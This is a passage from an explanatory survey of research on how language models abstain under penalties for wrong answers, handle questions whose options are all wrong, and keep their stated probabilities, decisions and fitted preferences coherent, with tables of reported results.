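No single penalty suits every question. Horokh and Rizzo report that in 2026 Anthropic used a net score that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Under that rule, a model should guess whenever it is more than 50% sure, but that threshold is too low for a question about how much weight an elevator can carry. The harm from a wrong answer can also vary for the same question. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but it can do harm if a hospital uses it to match a patient with a treatment.

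Kalai and his co-authors accept that the chosen threshold may be arbitrary but argue that stating it makes the grading fair. This addresses fairness, but a buyer still can't use a score at one threshold to judge a model for work that needs another. Reporting results at several thresholds would help.

A second difficulty is that the rule recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. "Probably the 1930s" is neither a full answer nor an abstention, and asking whether "founded" means opened or chartered might be the best reply. Scoring both as "I don't know" discourages models from giving such replies.

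Better scoring may also leave training unchanged. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that a new scoring rule for a benchmark directly changes what a model learns only if developers also train on that benchmark. Otherwise the rule works indirectly, by changing which models score well.

Penalties for wrong answers also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, quote DeepSeek-V3's reasoning on a GSM8K problem with a penalty of 5. In the problem, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah. Four years later his salary has risen by 40%, their salaries have "increased simultaneously", and the task is to find their combined salary. In its reasoning, the model labeled the wording ambiguous and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, but it then answered $99,076.92, which was wrong according to the key. Yet if both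 salaries rose by 40%, Adrien earned $56,000 and Lylah earned $40,000 / 1.3 × 1.4 = $43,076.92, which add up to the model's answer. The faulty item lowered the model's score by six points, from +1 to −5, compared with one point on an ordinary exam.

### What models do when told the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on questions with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for wrong answers, and on a version with no penalty. They prompted the models to maximise their expected score. On MedQA, a medical exam, and on GPQA, "I don't know" was a fifth option.

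No model abstained on any of MedQA's 1,273 questions, whatever the penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. They almost never abstained on GSM8K either. With a penalty of 1, answering nearly every GSM8K problem is sensible, since the models were right on 85% to 96% of them and needed to be only 50% sure. With a penalty of 100, they needed to be about 99% sure, and a model that answers everything and is right 96% of the time averages 0.96 − 100 × 0.04 = −3.04 points per question.

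Some models did abstain more as the penalty rose on GPQA, which is much harder. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and that of DeepSeek's ordinary chat model rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Difficulty may also help explain why the four models in Kalai's experiment abstained more when told the rule, because SimpleQA contains many obscure facts. Those models are also newer, which may be another reason.

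Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that developers need to train models to abstain. During reinforcement learning, their method gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows the results of four versions of Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, each trained with a different penalty. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.

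| Penalty in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score per question, penalty 1 | Score per question, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A training penalty of 1 nearly halved the number of wrong answers while barely reducing the number of right ones. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed about 19 right answers for every 2.5 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses 10 points, but not if it loses 1. In a similar experiment on logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything.

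They also trained one model on all the penalties, stating the current one in each prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the specialised versions. This is evidence against the hope that one model could be best at every stated threshold, although a 4-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to what the largest models can do.

In theory, a developer could get the same result by training a model to state calibrated confidence and withholding any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. This would use the Belief view for the probability and the Choice view for the decision. Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their own, which trains the model to abstain. The results were close for penalties of 0 and 1. For a penalty of 10, the confidence-trained model answered only 42.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 62.9% for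 the model trained to abstain, with nearly the same share of wrong answers. The threshold was 0.91, and many of the confidence-trained model's right answers had a stated confidence below that. Small calibration errors near the threshold can therefore cause many right answers to be withheld.

Other training methods give similar trade-offs. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training and abstained on 27.5% of GPQA questions afterwards. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for saying "I don't know" and finds that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

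### Questions whose options are all wrong

A model can also have a reason to abstain when it is certain of the answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses one instruction that tells the model to abstain if it is unsure and another that tells it to abstain if none of the choices is correct. A model that is certain 0 + 0 is 0 should still reject a list that offers only 1 and 4.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) used questions of this kind in *Wait, that's not an option*. They gave models addition problems, 400 questions from MMLU and 200 medical questions, each with two wrong options and an instruction to answer only A or B. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer. The table shows success rates on the addition problems. In the first column, the prompt included a warning that the answer might not be listed, and in the third,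 it included an instruction to pick an option regardless.

| Model | Warned | No hint | Told to pick anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after further training | 53% | 16% | 16% |

All five models scored at least 89% when one of the two options was right, so they could do the sums. When neither was right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always failed, but it almost always succeeded once a single sentence warned that the answer might be missing. Its wrong answers therefore probably came from following the format, not from a belief that 0 + 0 is 1. On the Choice view, it may have done nothing wrong, since a model that may reply only with A or B has no better option. That defence is weaker for GPT-4o, which failed even with the warning.

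Góral and colleagues suspect that training a model to be helpful makes it less willing to question an instruction. The Qwen results fit this, but the DeepSeekMath-7B results fit it only partly. Without a hint, the base version of DeepSeekMath-7B succeeded 92% of the time, the instruction-tuned version 12%, and the version trained further with reinforcement learning 100%. All these models are old, and the ones the researchers retested succeeded considerably more often when they could reason before answering.

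They also gave 50 people a quiz with 27 ordinary questions and 3 that had no right option. On average, people spotted 2.02 of the 3, and 14 people spotted none. The paper concludes that more than 80% of participants struggled, but its figures rule this out. The other 36 people must have spotted 101 of a possible 108, so at most 7 of them missed any, and at least 29 of the 50 spotted all three.

### Whether an extra option repairs the test

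A "none of the above" option lets a model reject every listed answer without disobeying the instructions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions with this option. Scores hardly changed when it replaced a wrong answer but fell steeply when it replaced the right one, from 90.8% to 65.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 90.1% to 60.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The fall was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and see that it is missing.

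In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 42.7%. Two reasoning models fell less, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.7% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning.

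There are other explanations. Exam writers usually list the right answer, and only about 2.5% of MMLU questions originally included "none of the above", so a model that isn't sure has some reason to prefer a specific option. Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" can also make a question ambiguous. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about the name for an unborn animal that has reached its basic form, where "an embryo" becomes tempting once "a fetus" is removed. They tried to filter out such questions. They also cite a study in which human students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was correct, a relative drop of 32%, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33%.

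Training can teach a model to use the "none of the above" option, though partly by making it choose that option more often in general. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong replies to questions that included the option. The model's score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was wrong.

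Newer models do better, but they still often answer questions that have no right option. In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answers from a set of multiple-choice questions and told 11 models that they could answer "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong option 12% of the time, and the other ten did so between 17% and 98% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of false answers on every benchmark in the paper, but that rate was 17% on the reading test QuALITY, 38% on GPQA and 54% on a set of medical questions with images.

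How often a model abstains also depends on how the permission to abstain is worded. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable questions about images. With an ordinary instruction that allowed abstaining, GPT-5 abstained on only 4.9% of the unanswerable questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.2%. A much stronger instruction raised these rates to 37.2% and 41.7%, but GPT-5's accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 61.8%, while Claude's barely changed. Asking GPT-5 to state its confidence under the ordinary instruction raised its abstention rate to 39.0%, about as high as with the stronger instruction.

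Models also struggle to abstain when they have no list of answers to choose from. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gave reasoning models free-form questions, some of which lacked the information needed to answer them. All the models abstained less reliably than people. The gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained was also larger than in versions of the same models without the reasoning training, and they tended to write at length on questions where they should have abstained.

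## Coherence among a model's answers, probabilities and choices

Suppose the institution in the founding-year example opened in 1931, and a tester asks whether it opened before 1930, before 1940 and before 1950. The right answers are no, yes and yes. One model answers yes to all three. Its first answer is wrong, but its answers are consistent, since all three would be true if the institution had opened in 1925. Another model answers no, yes and no. It also gets two out of three right, but its last two answers contradict each other, because anything that opened before 1940 also opened before 1950.

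Accuracy can't distinguish these models because it is measured one answer at a time, while coherence is a relation between answers. The same problem arises when models write their own answers instead of choosing from options. A model might write in one conversation that the institution opened in 1931, and in another that it turned 60 in 1996, which implies 1936. An exam with only one question about each institution would not reveal the contradiction. Only a perfect score guarantees coherence, because true answers can't contradict each other.

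Calibration doesn't show that a model's probabilities are coherent either, as Andrews points out. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but it might also have given 0.6 to each event's negation if the tester had asked.

### Dutch books

Andrews measures this kind of fault with a theorem de Finetti published in 1937. The model assigns a probability p to each event on a finite list, and a bettor can bet on any of the events at that price. With a stake of b, the bettor gains b × (1 − p) if the event happens and loses b × p if it doesn't, and the model takes the other side. A negative stake is a bet against the event. A *Dutch book* is a set of stakes with which the model loses money whichever events happen.

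De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability distribution assigns every listed event the probability the model stated. Checking for a Dutch book is therefore a complete test of whether the stated probabilities are coherent, just as Afriat's theorem provides a complete test for purchases.

The size of the best Dutch book measures how incoherent the model is:

L(p) = max over stakes of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (1ᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

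Here 1ᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The limit on the stakes makes L the profit the bettor can guarantee per unit staked.

In the smallest case, a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the bettor bets against both, with a stake of −0.5 on each. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the bettor loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on that one and gains 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on the other. The model therefore loses 0.10 whatever happens, and no other stakes do better for the bettor. For a pair like this, L is half the distance between the total and 1, so credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain also score 0.10.

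A computer can find the best stakes with a standard method called linear programming, but the work grows with the number of distinct outcomes. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have about a million (2²⁰) possible outcomes. The tester also has to know how the events are logically related. Andrews suggests building the events from a common set of outcomes, such as combinations of weather in Boston and New York, so that the relations are known in advance.

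A system can easily get a low score without knowing anything. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a study of a commercial system that outputs probabilities, gives an example in which each question has three possible labels. A system that always assigns 1/3 to a single label and 2/3 to its complement passes all of the study's checks but conveys nothing about any item.

### Early measurements

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. For each pair A and B, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B" and similar combinations. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

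- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. The models' errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs, like the first, averaged close to zero, while those with more plus signs, like the second, came out too high.

One explanation is that the model, or person, has coherent underlying probabilities but pulls every answer toward 0.5. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for "A and B", 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.5 for "A or B". If every report is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1, the reports are 0.34, 0.42, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.50. The first sum is still zero, because the added 0.1s cancel, but the second is 0.10. The incoherence would then arise when the model turns its beliefs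 into numbers. Zhu and Griffiths favour a version of this explanation, but they acknowledge that a rival one based on random noise fits their data equally well.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wanted a way to judge forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a model combine them into logically related groups, and asked forecasting models each question separately. They ran ten checks, each on 500 groups of questions.

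They also replaced the simple distance from 1 with a different measure of guaranteed profit. By simple distance, forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its negation are as bad as forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, since both totals are off by 0.10. But the second forecaster has put the chance of the negation at 1% in one answer and, by implication, 11% in the other. Paleka and colleagues assume a market whose payouts depend on the logarithms of the probabilities. For probabilities p and q of an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is then

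−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. A forecaster fails a check if the value is 0.01 or higher, so small inconsistencies between answers don't count as failures.

The table shows five of the checks, with failure rates for OpenAI's o1-mini on the prediction-market questions. The last column gives the correlation between inconsistency on each check and forecasting error across a range of 2024 models, first for market questions and then for news questions.

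| Check | What it requires | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 56% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable as P | 27% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conjunction | "P and Q" lies within the limits that P and Q set | 24% | 0.68, 0.54 |
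| Condition | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 0.92, 0.71 |

The correlations for the condition check are high partly because better models are better at most things. The models' error rates on MMLU also correlated with their forecasting errors, at 0.55 and 0.38. With all ten checks combined, inconsistency correlated with forecasting errors at 0.62 and 0.49 by the profit measure, only a little higher than for MMLU, and at 0.85 and 0.66 by a second, statistical measure.

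Making a model's forecasts more coherent didn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies on one or two checks. The new forecasts were more consistent on those checks, but not reliably on others. Training a model for accuracy may work better. Andrews notes that when Chandak and colleagues trained their forecaster on the outcomes of events, it also became more consistent on these checks, although they hadn't trained it for consistency.

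### Newer models

Newer models do well on simple checks when the related outcomes belong to one event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two such checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. *Beyond Calibration* also cites a near-perfect result for GPT-5 on the negation check.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models a harder task. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt includes each source's past record. In separate calls, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, and the probability of closure if the Gazette is careful and if it is careless. The correct values satisfy

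0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

where 0.258 is the probability that the Gazette is careful and 0.307 is the probability that the plant will close. A model's own answers should satisfy the same equation, whether or not they are correct.

Potash uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), to measure the gap between the direct answer and the one that the parts imply. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A model that got all the parts of this item right but directly answered 0.40 would have a gap of 0.41.

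A gap can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, or because its judgements really disagree. To separate these causes, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained after removing the variation due to wording.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
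| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The last column can exceed the first because it comes from a subset of items and gives large gaps more weight. Its margins of error are wide, and for Opus, Grok and GLM they include zero. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's gap but much less of Gemini's.

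The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly perfect on synthetic items that stated every number and left only the calculation. The gaps were largest when the prompt described the sources in words and the claim combined several linked facts, reaching 0.80 for Haiku but only 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek used nearly 17,000.

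Within every model, a larger gap between the two estimates went with a larger error. Answers with a gap above 0.5 were between 2.2 and 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same thing are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. But a tester can calculate the gap without knowing the truth, so it could be useful as a warning. The gap doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the two were far apart, the direct estimate was usually worse for Gemini and usually better for Haiku.

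Models are less consistent when they forecast real events. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists Dutch books built from answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 gave in separate chats, on subjects such as Nvidia's share price and control of the Donbas. Some of these answers fail tests as basic as the negation check. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026) still described inconsistency as an important weakness of forecasting agents. A likely reason Potash found more consistency is that the prompt contained all the evidence. A model forecasting a share price has to generate the relevant considerations itself, and may generate different ones in each chat.

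*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* proposes a system that generates questions related to the original one, forecasts each of them, and then reconciles the forecasts using both the numbers and the reasoning behind them. This improved both consistency and accuracy, which Paleka and colleagues' adjustment had not done. Their adjustment used only the numbers, and it's impossible to tell from 0.6 and 0.6 alone which forecast is wrong.

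### Whether stated probabilities explain decisions

A model with coherent probabilities might still ignore them when it acts, which would matter to both views of rationality. The expected-utility rule requires the chooser's credences. If a model's stated probabilities aren't the ones behind its choices, a tester who applies the rule to the stated ones may call a sensible choice irrational.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's actions are consistent with its stated probabilities, without assuming any particular utility function. Their first condition is that the stated probability must be *sufficient* for the decision, meaning that once a tester knows that probability, the model's action should give no further information about the truth.

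Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of having a disease. It then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, 20 of whom have it, and clears the other 60, 10 of whom have it. Thirty of the 100 are ill, so the stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But half of the patients it diagnosed are ill, compared with a sixth of those it cleared. The model must have used information about the patients that its stated probability left out.

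The second condition is that the model's choices shift in the right direction as its stated probability rises. A cautious model may diagnose a disease at a stated probability of 0.10 and a bolder one at 0.60, but neither should diagnose it less often as that probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions if and only if its behaviour matches that of some agent who believes the stated probabilities and chooses rationally, allowing for some randomness. A match doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, because a sufficiently skilled deceiver could also produce one.

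One study tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Two tasks used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used expert-built statistical models of fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times. Each language model gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

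In a statistical test, the stated probability was not sufficient in any of the 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama.

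The reductions behind these averages vary widely between tasks. For heart disease, the reduction was fairly large, at 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Adding the action clearly improved the prediction in only eight of the 16 combinations, and in four it didn't improve it at all. The models did better on the second condition. Their choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violated the condition in one, Llama on fever.

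Yamin and colleagues also ran a check like Potash's, comparing each model's probability of disease with the probability implied by its answers about another patient attribute. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical program, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this check. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with each other.

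### One belief behind sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues tested whether one stated number captures everything a model uses. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder, the second of whom had also worked on that study, asked how much of a model's behaviour a single number can predict. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- *Medicine.* Does a patient in an American health survey have chronic kidney disease?
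- *A game.* Is a particular player secretly a werewolf, judging by the transcript of a game of Werewolf?
- *Social science.* In an experiment with two conditions, which produced the higher average result?

For each case, the model had to give 16 outputs. Three were reports of probability: a number, a choice from five ranges and a choice from five phrases such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 were one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and four decision problems presented in three ways each. For example, one problem was presented as a rule to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%, as a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not, and as a screening decision in which missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. These three versions are equivalent for a model that maximises its expected score.

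Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number z, the model's degree of belief. The chance that the model takes a given action depends on z through

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z), with β above 0

so it can only rise as z rises. They estimated α and β for each decision from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse.

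For the strongest models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time (a *concordance* of 0.8 to 0.95), where chance is 50%. They also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs (R²). Both figures were much lower for weak models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

In the best models, the single stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that strong models' stated probabilities are good but imperfect summaries. Smolin and Wilder also measured how much the decisions revealed about the truth beyond what the inferred belief revealed, and found it was less than 5% on their scale for highly capable models.

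Strong models also followed instructions more closely than weak ones. When told to act at a probability of 20%, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to that threshold in all three versions of the problem. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision. They still acted more often as the inferred belief rose, so they may have ranked cases by likelihood without consistently turning that ranking into numbers. Their reluctance to bet could also be ordinary risk aversion.

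Large differences between cases can make such predictions easy. Anyone assessing kidney disease will judge an old patient with diabetes to be at higher risk than a healthy young one, so two unconnected procedures for stating probabilities and making decisions would still tend to agree. Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments partly addresses this. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked questions that continued from each piece of reasoning. Answers that shared the same reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers from different reasoning about the same case, so the connection isn't due only to differences between patients.

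Typically, about half of the variation in a model's stated probability for a single case came from differences in the reasoning it wrote before giving the probability. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation might involve a separate agent. If so, a Dutch book made from two conversations would be like one made from two people's opinions.

### Stated against implied probabilities

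A model's stated probabilities can be badly wrong when they are about its own choices. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o act as a shopper choosing between two brands of nappies. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents. They ran the model 1,000 times at each of 16 Pampers prices.

When asked to choose, the model almost always bought Pampers while they cost less than Huggies, and generally bought them less often as the price rose further. In a separate prompt about the same shop, Sun and Zhang asked for the probability of buying each brand. The stated probability for Pampers stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 at every price. At 25 cents, the model bought the same brand nearly every time, far more consistently than its stated probabilities implied.

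The probabilities that the model gave to the brand names as it wrote its choice were a much better guide. At a temperature of 1, the software draws the brand from exactly these probabilities, so over many runs their average must match each brand's share of purchases. Sun and Zhang call this measure "model belief", but they take no position on whether the model believes anything. The measure is closer to a tendency to choose, and it depends on the answer format. When they required a one-word answer, the model's choices responded more sharply to price.

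This result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. GPT-4o is much older than the strongest models they tested, and whether a patient has kidney disease is a fact independent of the model, whereas the model itself determines which nappies it will buy. To answer correctly, GPT-4o would have had to predict its own behaviour in another conversation. It may instead have estimated something like the brand's share among real shoppers.

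### Contradictions and possibilities outside the list

In all these tests, the tester decides in advance which events and actions count, even when the model can write any number. Smolin and Wilder's questions, for example, each have two possible states, and the model makes each decision once. Much of what people ask of a model doesn't come with a set of events and actions chosen in advance.

A ten-page history of the institution might give 1931 as the opening year on the first page and mention a sixtieth anniversary in 1996 on the ninth. To catch this, a tester couldn't rely on a set of forecasting questions and would have to extract the claims from the text, notice that these two are related, and check that the anniversary isn't that of the royal charter.

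Other failures involve answers the model never wrote. The model in the earlier example thought of only two causes for the institution's closure, a lack of money and a merger, when the real cause was a fire. If it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 1 and no Dutch book exists. If the tester then asks about a fire in a separate conversation and the model says 0.2, the total becomes 1.2. The model now looks incoherent because the tester added a cause, though its beliefs may not have changed.

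A defender of these tests can reply that coherence makes sense only for a fixed set of propositions. De Finetti's theorem begins with a finite list of events, and without one there are no bets to place and no distribution to look for. On this view, a model that fails to think of a fire has searched badly for answers, and a coherence test shouldn't be blamed for missing that.

The reply is right about the definition. Even *logical induction*, which Andrews mentions as a relative of de Finetti's theory, keeps part of this restriction, because its statements come from a language fixed at the start. It applies to a reasoner that is still working out how mathematical statements are related, and requires only that no computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from that reasoner.

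The reply doesn't show that the tester has to write the list of propositions. A tester could take them from the model's own text and apply de Finetti's test to them, so the test could also be used on the ten-page history. The hard part would be extracting the claims reliably.

The fire, however, would not appear on any list drawn from the model's text. Coherence still requires any third cause, named or not, to have probability 0, because the model gave 0.6 and 0.4 to two causes that exclude each other. A more careful model might have assigned 0.5 and 0.3, leaving 0.2 for causes it hadn't identified. Both assignments are coherent, though only the second can give a fire some probability without lowering the other two, and coherence doesn't determine how much probability to reserve for unidentified causes.

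## Measuring values and safety by forced choice and by free response

The founding-year question has a right answer whether or not the tester lists it, but a question about which of two outcomes a model would prefer does not. What a tester concludes about the model's values may therefore depend on how the tester asks the question.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In the preference survey described earlier, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies.

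Unlike GARP, which a chooser passes or fails, their method allows for noise. In a *Thurstonian model*, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

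Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a kayak 69% of the time, and the kayak over $10 84% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the square root of the sum of any two is 1. Since Φ(0.5) = 0.69 and Φ(1) = 0.84, mean utilities of 0 for the $10, 1 for the kayak and 1.5 for the parrot fit both figures. They also imply that the model will choose the parrot over the $10 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) = 0.93. Unequal variances could fit a lower figure, but not one below 69%. If the model usually chose the $10 over the parrot, its preferences would form a cycle and no utilities could fit all three pairs.

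500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so software chose which pairs to use. It favoured pairs whose utilities looked close and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted the models' choices.

Across 23 models, the predictions improved as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, put pages of software logs before them or relabelled the options. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge in language models as the models grow.

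They also tested whether these utilities predict what a model writes when it isn't given a list of options. One question asked which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. Across the questions, the largest models named the item with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so forced choices are an informative but imperfect guide to free-form answers.

The gap was wider for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Mazeika and colleagues trained it to match the forced choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its free-form answers that named the option its forced choices ranked highest fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They describe this as mostly preserved, but after the training seven in ten free-form answers did not name that option.

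### Improving an outcome one step at a time

Utilities that fit a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoning that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier survey and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property. For example, a generator might range from poor to excellent. They kept only the sets of versions, or "ladders", whose order a second model, GPT-5.5, could recover.

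Each tested model then compared every step of every ladder with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and comparison outcome, this gives seven percentages, one per step, showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome. If the model is coherent, the percentages should never fall from one step to the next.

Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series passed on average. But when the models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The table shows the pass rates for four of the models.

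| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning raised the scores of all four models, though it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Size helped less consistently, since the mid-sized GPT-5.4 model beat the largest one in both columns.

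The test is strict in that a series fails if it slips at a single step, even from 0.50 to 0.48. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a slip, only about 61% of series would pass, which is close to the average Ajayi and colleagues found. Most series moved almost entirely in one direction, and a curve that never reversed direction accounted for 93% of their variation on average.

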